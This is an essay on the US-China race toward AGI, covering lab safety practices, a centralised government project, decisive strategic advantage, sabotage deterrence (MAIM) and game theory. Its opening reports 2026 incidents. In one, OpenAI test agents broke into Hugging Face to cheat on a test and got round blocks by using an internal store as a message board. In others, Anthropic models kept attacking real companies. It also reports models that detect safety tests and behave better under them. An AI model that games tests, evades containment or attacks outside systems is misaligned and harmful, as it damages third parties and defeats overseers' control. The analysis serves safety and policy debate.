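The best-known accident began as a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. The company had given its agents difficult problems and reduced their usual safeguards. The agents got onto the internet, found exposed login details, and used them to break into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test answers so they could cheat.

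OpenAI had seen warning signs two months earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that staff noticed in May that agents were using an internal software store as a message board, and blocked it. The agents kept finding other ways to reach the internet. In early July they overloaded the store and caused an outage, but the managers who handled the outage didn't know about the message board. Some agents objected to parts of the attack on ethical grounds, and others carried on without them.

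OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

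The three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and kept attacking. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, in which case publishing the package would be wrong, but reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but accepts that three cases from different tests can't establish it.

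Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*. Several leading American companies have therefore failed to contain their models during tests, when they should have been watching most closely.

The delays in finding the breaches matter most for the argument about leads, because a company can't use its lead to stop and fix a fault it hasn't noticed. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the break-in ended. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and the company found it in July.

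These accidents are not evidence that AI systems have started to pursue their own plans against humanity. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Both companies had also removed safeguards they use in their public products. Anthropic describes its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models good aims. It has an interest in that interpretation, and a wrong setting can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a company was real. Anthropic is in talks with METR about an independent review.

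The accidents also don't show that American labs are more dangerous than Chinese ones. The number of known incidents depends on how many happen, how many the company notices and how many it reports. If one lab has ten accidents and reports half of them, while another has 20 and reports none, the first will look worse. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium says a major AI incident could lead Beijing to withhold information, as it did with Covid-19.

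### How careful are the labs in each country?

American labs publish more about safety, while Chinese labs face more binding rules. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute released safety grades that seven experts had given nine companies, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But Anthropic scored 2.66 and Elon Musk's xAI only 0.65, below both Zhipu and Alibaba. The spread among the American companies was almost twice the gap between the two countries' averages, so which American company is in front matters a great deal.

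The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the evidence the experts reviewed ended on June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in. Even the better grades are good only by comparison. Anthropic's score amounts to a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

Chinese companies publish much less safety testing than the leading American ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, and found safety results for 31 of them. The companies had published results by the day of release for only nine, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure, and many of the 857 were probably minor versions that an American company wouldn't have written a report on either.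 The more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer has published tests of a frontier text model that cover all three of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major releases.

Counting companies instead of models makes China look better. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found that five of China's ten leading AI companies had reported some safety results in the year to May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Companies may also test in private. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it tests for safety throughout development. Outsiders can't check how thoroughly it does so. The state-affiliated institute CAICT has run its own safety benchmark since 2024, with companies taking part,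 according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Even published results can mislead, because some models recognise when they are being tested and behave better. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on one measure of this ability. American models can do it too, so safety claims from both countries are less reliable.

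All five American companies in the index have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers the companies test for and what they will do if they find them. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full one, although China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. But the Future of Life Institute says the American frameworks sometimes lack measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

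China is ahead on binding rules. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register the model first, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. In May 2026 officials also issued a policy telling developers to improve their ability to detect and block agents that misbehave, and are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The United States has laws in a few states but mostly voluntary promises at the federal level.

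The Chinese rules have gaps where the dangers of frontier AI are greatest. Developers have no legal duty to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. China's latest safety framework mentions models that deceive their testers, escape from test environments or improve themselves, but it is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. He adds that the binding rules for generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public. They would apparently not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Rules finalised in April require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, but a company's own committee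 is weaker protection than an outside inspector.

Beijing may also worry less about loss of control than about other risks. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

Releasing open weights is the hardest practice to judge. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Two members of Congress have proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would require companies to remain able to shut down their models, but no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. Trivium says about 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face are derived from Chinese models. A dangerous flaw in one of those Chinese models could therefore spread widely.

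But open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after finding the more restricted American models less useful. Outsiders can also study an open model without the developer's permission. As models become more capable, the risks of openness grow relative to these benefits, because a single user with a model that could design a biological weapon might do more harm than many defenders could prevent.

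### Would one government project be safer?

A single American project would have fewer competitors to fear. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging the American labs cut the chance of disaster by more than half, provided China didn't become more hostile. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that one project could also apply the same limits to all its work, and no American competitor could gain by applying looser ones. The project's better security would also protect more of the American lead.

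On the other hand, separate companies can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose five labs share a hidden fault and each has a 50 percent chance of finding and publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 97 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single project. But having more labs also makes a catastrophe more likely. If each of five labs has a 5 percent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one lab does is 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single, equally careful project. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes the labs are independent, which overstates both effects.

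Which effect matters more depends on how bad the accidents are. The accidents of 2026 were small enough to learn from, and Anthropic found its own because OpenAI had published about its accidents. While accidents stay that small, several labs that report openly are probably safer than one merged lab. Once a single failure could be irreversible, having fewer developers becomes much more attractive. Merging the labs too early would therefore lose the useful warnings they give each other.

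Secrecy can create dangers. During the Manhattan Project, workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know enough about what they were making to store it safely. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw that they could accidentally start a nuclear chain reaction by keeping too much enriched uranium together, especially in water. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the physics, which meant relaxing the secrecy. In an AGI project, the people who run the computers might miss a warning sign because nobody had told them what the model could do.

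A secret government project would also face less outside scrutiny. METR, Britain's AISI, journalists and accident victims can all put pressure on a company now. A secret project could classify its failures, and AISI, as a foreign institute, would probably lose access. Officials might have good reasons to hide a weakness from China, but they could use the same reasons to hide their own mistakes from Congress.

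Chessen and Martell add that secret, centralised development would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public distrust AI. They compare AI with nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons. But by their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. A project that controlled its models perfectly could still be dangerous if a president or a few officials used them to escape elections and courts.

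### Building safety into a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven features that would make a centralised project safer, most of them borrowed from existing institutions.

| Feature | How it would work | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reporting | Staff report each quarter, after every set increase in compute, and whenever a listed ability appears | CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence |
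| Right to stop | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer halts need senior approval | Toyota's production lines |
| Oversight board | Independent civilian experts approve each new stage, by a supermajority for the riskiest steps | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk estimates | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
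| Crisis planning | A separate body tracks China and plans for theft, threats of war and attempted coups | The Pentagon's former Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping an AI agreement | A joint US-Soviet experiment in 1988 |
| Limits on AI researchers | The board sets which decisions AI may make and how far it may speed up the work | – |

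Some of these features address failures that have already happened. With faster reporting, the OpenAI managers who handled the July outage might have known about the message board their colleagues had found in May. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

The board would have more power than any safety committee at an AI company. Congress would give it legal authority to block the training of a larger model or the use of a new one inside the project. Before each stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the board out of decisions about how to use AI against rivals, though she admits that officials can't fully separate those decisions from decisions about safety. Fear of China could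 influence how much risk the board considers acceptable, even if nobody gave it an order.

Most of these protections don't require one central project. Congress could give a similar board authority over private labs, require safety cases from them and protect employees who halt a training run. The labs would then face the same limits, and several teams could still check each other's work. The safety argument for centralising therefore rests mainly on better protection against theft and on ending the race between American labs.

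Hastings-Woodhouse does not study the danger of concentrated power, beyond suggesting emergency shutdowns or military intervention if insiders attempt a coup. She acknowledges that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. If the pause looked likely to last, she would want the US government to tell China about it, ideally with evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the claims of a secret American project built to beat China.

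## What would the winner gain?

The winner would probably gain a richer economy and better weapons some months before its rival, but not the power to dominate that rival. Dominating a nuclear-armed country would require a reliable way to stop nuclear retaliation, and nobody has shown that AI could provide one. If superintelligence were that powerful, the race would be much more dangerous, because the losing side would have a strong reason to attack first and the winner might lose control of what it had built.

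### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

The first country to build AGI or superintelligence would need four things to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

| Requirement | Why the winner needs it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A large gap in ability | A slightly better model doesn't win wars | China is six to nine months behind and can copy or steal |
| Quick conversion into power | Ideas have to become factories, weapons and trained forces | Production and training can take years |
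| An answer to nuclear retaliation | One surviving warhead can destroy a city | Defenders have many ways to hide and deliver warheads |
| The will to use the advantage in time | A rival that is left alone catches up | The United States left the Soviet Union alone in the 1940s |

If American labs automated AI research first, even a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* treats fully automated research as the most plausible path to dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get that far ahead. They point out that American models improved steadily from 2022 to 2025 without leaving China behind, and that China could probably steal a model it couldn't build.

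Even a large lead in AI ability would take time to turn into military power. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. An AGI might produce a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, but people would still have to build the factories, agree on thousands of design choices and train forces to use the drones. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that AGI will take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces.

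Suppose the United States reaches AGI 6.5 months before China, and each country then takes 24 months to put new weapons into service. The United States would have better weapons for 6.5 months, but China would have had two years to prepare for them. If China's factories allowed it to deploy its weapons in 18 months instead, the American advantage would last about two weeks. A country behind in AI but better at manufacturing could therefore reach AGI second and still have new weapons almost as soon as its rival.

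Cyberattacks are an exception because they need no factories. Fearon accepts that an AGI could greatly help an invasion if it removed every enemy intrusion from its own side's networks and disabled the enemy's military communications. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, and he expects the benefit to be greatest in the short run, before the enemy adapts.

### The rival's nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon argues that AGI would change this only if it enabled either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks both are very unlikely.

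Simple arithmetic shows why a first strike is so hard. Suppose the defender has 100 missile launchers, submarines and bombers, and the attacker is equally likely to destroy each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Even if AI raised the success rate from 90 to 99 percent, which would be an extraordinary military achievement, the attacker would still probably lose a city. The table treats each attempt as independent, but one fault in the attacker's software could save many targets, and one successful cyberattack on the defender's command system could disable many weapons. To guard against such a cyberattack, Fearon suggests cutting command systems off from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. He adds that any disruption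 would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so its leaders wouldn't know whether the true success rate was 99.9 percent or 95 percent. The defender could worsen the attacker's odds with decoys, or with weapons that missile defences can't stop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances. In an extreme case, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance.

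Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be like. They note that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological weapons are now a real danger. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and commanders. His argument is strong for AGI that works at about the level of skilled people, but weaker for superintelligence, because a list of known defences can't rule out an attack that no human has thought of.

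Fear of a first strike could be dangerous even if no first strike would work. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a weapon. If Chinese leaders thought an American AI was about to find all their submarines, they might give commanders more freedom to launch, or attack before the AI was ready.

### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks supporters of racing what they would do after winning. He supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders would then know that AGI is possible, have an American example to copy, and start their own crash programme. America could hack Chinese labs, bomb them, sell China access to AGI, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China catches up. Gwern doubts that an American government would choose any option that made its lead permanent. He adds that asking the AGI for a better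 idea wouldn't help if the government has already refused to carry out every idea that would work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to oversee an international safety regime for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the present administration would make safety its aim.

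The United States has been in a similar position before. It was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. A few prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union while it had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. President Truman did not attack, nor did he use the monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb programme.

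The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave Truman only limited power over the Soviet Union. In February 1948, communists backed by Moscow took control of Czechoslovakia. That June, Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he kept the city supplied by flying in food and coal. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe before those bombs decided a war.

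American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within weeks. A government that expects four more years of superiority has little reason to start a terrible war now. A future president could also misjudge how long an AI lead would last, and that lead would be a matter of months.

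The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences make an AI lead look more useful than the bomb was. Unlike a bomb, a model can help build a better model, so the gap might widen during the monopoly. AI would also offer quieter ways to use an advantage. For example, a president who would never bomb Shanghai might approve a cyberattack that kept Chinese training runs from finishing.

Other differences make an AI lead look weaker than the American nuclear lead of 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while China now has hundreds of warheads. AI is also easier to copy than the bomb was, by theft or by distilling any AGI that American companies sold. The 1940s show that a government can have a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and no politically acceptable way to preserve it, though they don't prove that a winner would hold back again.

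### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that a race under those conditions would lead to war, loss of control or the end of liberal democracy.

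Katzke and Futerman begin with the risk of war. If superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence, and attacking data centres or chip factories could look safer to them than waiting. Katzke and Futerman think America could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how close the project was, or expected to win. They reject all three. If China didn't understand, America would have no reason to race. A project of that size would be hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

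Their first rejection is too quick, because China might not understand today but might in three years. An American president could want to finish before then, which would be a coherent reason to race.

Chinese leaders might also decide not to attack even if they understood the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, that cyberattacks may not stop a project, and that it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over computers that seem to be doing nothing harmful. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow and steal, partly because its leaders may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. So a race would raise the risk of war if both governments believed in a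 decisive advantage, but the argument doesn't show that war would be likely.

If Chinese spies can get into the American project, China can keep pace and the American advantage disappears. Better security might keep them out, but China would then have more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also mean putting the work in one place, which would make the project easier to destroy.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that if AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, loss of control would be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because such an advantage would require very fast progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways to control the system. If progress were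 slow, other countries would have time to copy it or interfere.

The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood is less certain. A country might gain a decisive advantage from systems that only do narrow jobs, such as tracking submarines, and never act on their own. Katzke and Futerman reply that much of the military value would come from systems that pursue goals independently. Experts disagree about how hard such systems would be to control. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

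Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing looks rational despite the danger. Suppose America thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build a superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cared only about national survival would accept the 10 percent risk and race.

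The answer changes once the risk of war is included. If the American project also has a 15 percent chance of provoking a disastrous war, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, and holding back is safer. The two choices are equally dangerous when the risk of war is about 11 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out the chance of war if China builds superintelligence first. But they show that a supporter of racing has to estimate the risk of war, as well as argue that losing to China would be worse than a small risk of losing control.

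This argument applies only to people who want America to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman say a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They conclude that both governments would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other to keep to it.

### Power inside the winning country

The third danger "The Manhattan Trap" describes is that the American system of government would not survive an American victory. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, the people in charge of it would have a similar advantage over Congress, the courts and voters. Those in charge might be the heads of one company, the leaders of a national project or a few security officials. Katzke and Futerman think this advantage would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

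A president who wants to rule illegally today needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to obey him, and many would refuse. AI systems could do some of their jobs. Fearon cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how leaders could seize power with AI workers loyal, perhaps secretly, only to them. Katzke and Futerman therefore want any superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. They doubt that anyone could work out how to do this in a secret project trying to finish before China.

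Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to keep such power in check, and America's nuclear monopoly gives him some support. Truman held sole authority over a weapon that no other country had, and American democracy survived. But an atomic bomb is nearly useless for governing, whereas a superintelligence might read citizens' messages, write propaganda and replace officials who resign.

The danger also depends on who controls the system. Several competing companies would be harder for one person to capture than a single project, and independent inspectors could watch for hidden loyalties. Katzke and Futerman show that an American victory wouldn't automatically be a victory for democracy. They don't estimate how well these protections would work, so they haven't shown that democracy would probably fall. Many people would still prefer that risk to a Chinese superintelligence under a government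 that already has few checks. A proper comparison would also include the chance that neither country builds a superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a decisive advantage looked possible, the trailing country might try to stop the leader from reaching it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, no country tries to dominate through AI because its rivals would wreck the attempt.

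Any major power with the means could sabotage a rival's AI project, including the United States if China took the lead. It would start by spying to learn how close the rival was to superintelligence. Hackers or insiders could then quietly spoil the rival's training runs. If that failed, the attacker could openly use cyberattacks to shut down the power or cooling at a data centre. Bombing the data centre would be a last resort. The attacks would have to come before the rival had superintelligence, because it might then be too strong to stop.

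Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage alone would make both governments hold back, giving them time to work on safety. In the scenario *AI 2027* describes, however, the United States attacks China's project and does little damage.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Governments might hide a project underground or spread it across many sites. A rival might not know who had sabotaged its computers, and it could rebuild or move the work. Leaders also see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war, and both governments would have to change that view for MAIM to work.

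A reply posted under their article proposes a clearer threshold, which is when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated research. Its author expects that stage to last for months and to be visible to a rival. This is the best answer to the problem of small steps, but companies are likely to automate research gradually, so a spy would have to distinguish a lab where AI does 90 percent of the work from one where it does everything. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the same difficulty in general terms, noting that the plan assumes other countries can detect and interrupt some level of progress before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

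A simple condition shows when an attack would make sense. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would lead to domination, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *q* the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If such a war would be *r* times as bad as domination, attacking is worthwhile only when

*ps* > *qr*

With *r* set at 2, the attacker can accept the following risks of nuclear war.

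| Situation | *p* | *s* | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threat, exposed project | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Clear threat, hidden or dispersed project | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Unclear threat, exposed project | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| Unclear threat, hidden or dispersed project | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how the two main criticisms reinforce each other. An attack that looks reasonable against an obvious, exposed project becomes reckless when the attacker isn't sure what the project can do or where it is. The leader knows this too and may decide the threat is a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which would make the first step alarming for China.

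The leader could try to deter the attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's AI industry in return. Mueller doubts this would be enough, because the losing country might be happy to see both projects destroyed. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

Better protection of AI labs could also make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if labs become very hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals can threaten them only with missiles. A rival that could once have sabotaged a training run would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power. Deterrence therefore depends on leaving projects somewhat exposed, as Barnett and Scher also argue. The US government would have to persuade or compel several private firms to accept that exposure. A single national project would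 be an easier target, which might make deterrence more stable but would also make an attack more tempting.

MAIM is more convincing as a description of a real danger than as a reliable way to keep the peace. Chinese or American leaders might well sabotage a project that frightened them, whether or not anyone had agreed on rules. Neither government can be sure what the other would do, so the threat is hard to rely on as a deterrent but also hard to dismiss.

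Rendall and colleagues add that the race could cause a war even if nobody deliberately attacked an AI project. A losing country that feared people would react too slowly might let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Secret cyberattacks could leave a government believing that its forces worked when they didn't. Because nobody can count AI ability the way inspectors count missiles, both governments could enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win.

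In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the long, confusing period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race could be safer because each country would know where it stood. A secret national project might be faster, but it would lack the openness her argument depends on.

### If the gains come gradually

The race may have no finish line. Katzke and Futerman accept that AGI could spread gradually through the economy, as steam power and electricity did. Countries would then benefit from using it well, and the one that built it first would not necessarily gain most. Other countries could follow closely enough to keep up militarily.

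Gradual gains can still be very large. The table shows how much bigger the American economy would be when China reached AGI than it would have been with continued growth of 2 percent a year. It assumes that growth speeds up as soon as a country has AGI, and that both countries then grow at the same new rate.

| American lead | Growth rises to 10% a year | Growth rises to 30% a year | Growth rises to 100% a year |
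|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 4% | 14% | 44% |
| 1 year | 8% | 27% | 96% |
| 2 years | 16% | 62% | 284% |

At 10 percent growth, a 6.5-month lead would be worth about $1.2 trillion a year to an economy of $30 trillion. That is a large gain, but it would not put the United States in control of China. Only the fastest growth rates produce the kind of gap people associate with domination, and the need to build factories and power stations, along with legal limits, would make those rates hard to reach. The actual gain would probably be smaller than the table shows, because businesses take time to adopt new technology and China could do a lot with slightly older models.

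A large economic lead once allowed one country to overpower another. In the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, Britain used steamships and better guns to defeat China, which had a far larger population. But Britain had been industrialising for more than half a century, and China had no weapon that could threaten London. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have broken the link between wealth and conquest, so even a much richer America couldn't safely invade China.

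Smaller military gains would still matter. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take territory from Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine has used them to hold back Russia. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, or help the United States and Taiwan sink an invasion fleet. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender overall, since attackers have to move across open ground or water where sensors can find them. He thinks the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers would depend at least as much on which country cared more about the territory as on which had better forces.

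The evidence up to late 2026 fits the gradual view better than the decisive one. American models have stayed ahead for years, and the United States has not gained any obvious new power over China. The past few years are only a limited guide, because this could change if AI begins to improve itself without human help. People who expect gradual gains can want the United States to stay ahead in chips, models and the use of AI without accepting a serious risk of nuclear war or loss of control to reach more advanced AI a few months earlier.

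## Is there a better option than racing?

A slowdown that both countries could check would probably be better for each of them than an all-out race, unless the race is fairly safe or the United States is almost certain to win. That option wasn't yet available in early December 2026. Neither government had agreed to slow down, and no inspectors were checking either country's data centres. The two governments had agreed only to talk about AI's dangers, warn each other of accidents and, more vaguely, keep people involved in military decisions.

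### The case for racing

A supporter of racing can accept that racing is dangerous and still believe that holding back would be worse. If China will race anyway, as advocates usually argue, American restraint would remove only the danger from American labs and would give China the lead.

A Chinese victory could also be permanent. A dictatorship that had replaced its soldiers and officials with obedient AI might never fall, and if it dominated other countries, nobody outside could remove it either. Someone who expects this may reasonably accept a real risk of accidents to prevent it.

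Countries can also gain by breaking promises of restraint when nobody checks that they are kept. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and didn't admit the truth until 1992. The cheating gave the Soviet Union no power over the United States, which still had nuclear weapons. But if AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage, a country that cheated on an AI agreement could gain that advantage before the other country found out.

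Waiting also has a downside, because AGI might cure diseases and make people richer. About 62 million people die each year. If AGI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, or 0.08 percent of the world's population. A year's delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points. So the downside of waiting is a good reason to hurry only for people who think the danger is tiny or that delay would barely reduce it.

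Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

### What racers may be getting wrong

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself. They define a government as racing if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's developers. But a government can restrict a rival's access to chips and still regulate its own labs, so export controls alone don't commit the United States to a race.

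Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers underestimate the danger because they worry about too few kinds of disaster. AI systems might seize power, or people might seize power with AI that obeys them. Fear of a rival's AGI might cause a preventive war. Rapid change might disrupt one part of society after another until the whole system failed. Or people might gradually hand control to machines because companies and governments that did so outcompeted the rest.

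Making AI obey its developers would directly solve only the first of these problems. If each of the five had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent, and perfectly obedient AI would lower it only to 19 percent. Obedient AI could even make people more likely to seize power, since it would be more useful to them. Preventing the other four disasters depends partly on laws, treaties and public debate, which take time no matter how good the models are.

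In response to the argument about safety research, they say that racing leaves less time to study each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long with each model before a stronger one replaces it. The loss would be smaller if AI assistants sped up safety research as much as everything else. But a country trying to win has a reason to use those assistants to make its next model more capable instead.

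They also think racers overestimate the benefit of winning. The best AI might easily defeat a rival whose models were many generations older, but not one a single generation behind. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap, but would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result. Mateusz adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

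Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a weaker answer to the claim that China will race anyway. They argue that no rival is certain to race and that restraint makes racing less likely, but they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025, they pointed out that governments were spending little on frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open to everyone. Since then, fewer researchers have moved to the United States, and in June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. But China has not visibly started a national AGI project, so their point that no rival is certain to race still holds.

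### How the game changes with the payoffs

The disagreement can be modeled as a game in which each country either races or holds back. If racing leaves each country better off whatever the other does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race even though both would be better off if neither did. If the best outcome for each is that both hold back, the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will hunt a hare if he expects the others to leave.

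Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the game as racers see it and change the payoffs one step at a time. Each number in the table is what a country gets from its choice. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

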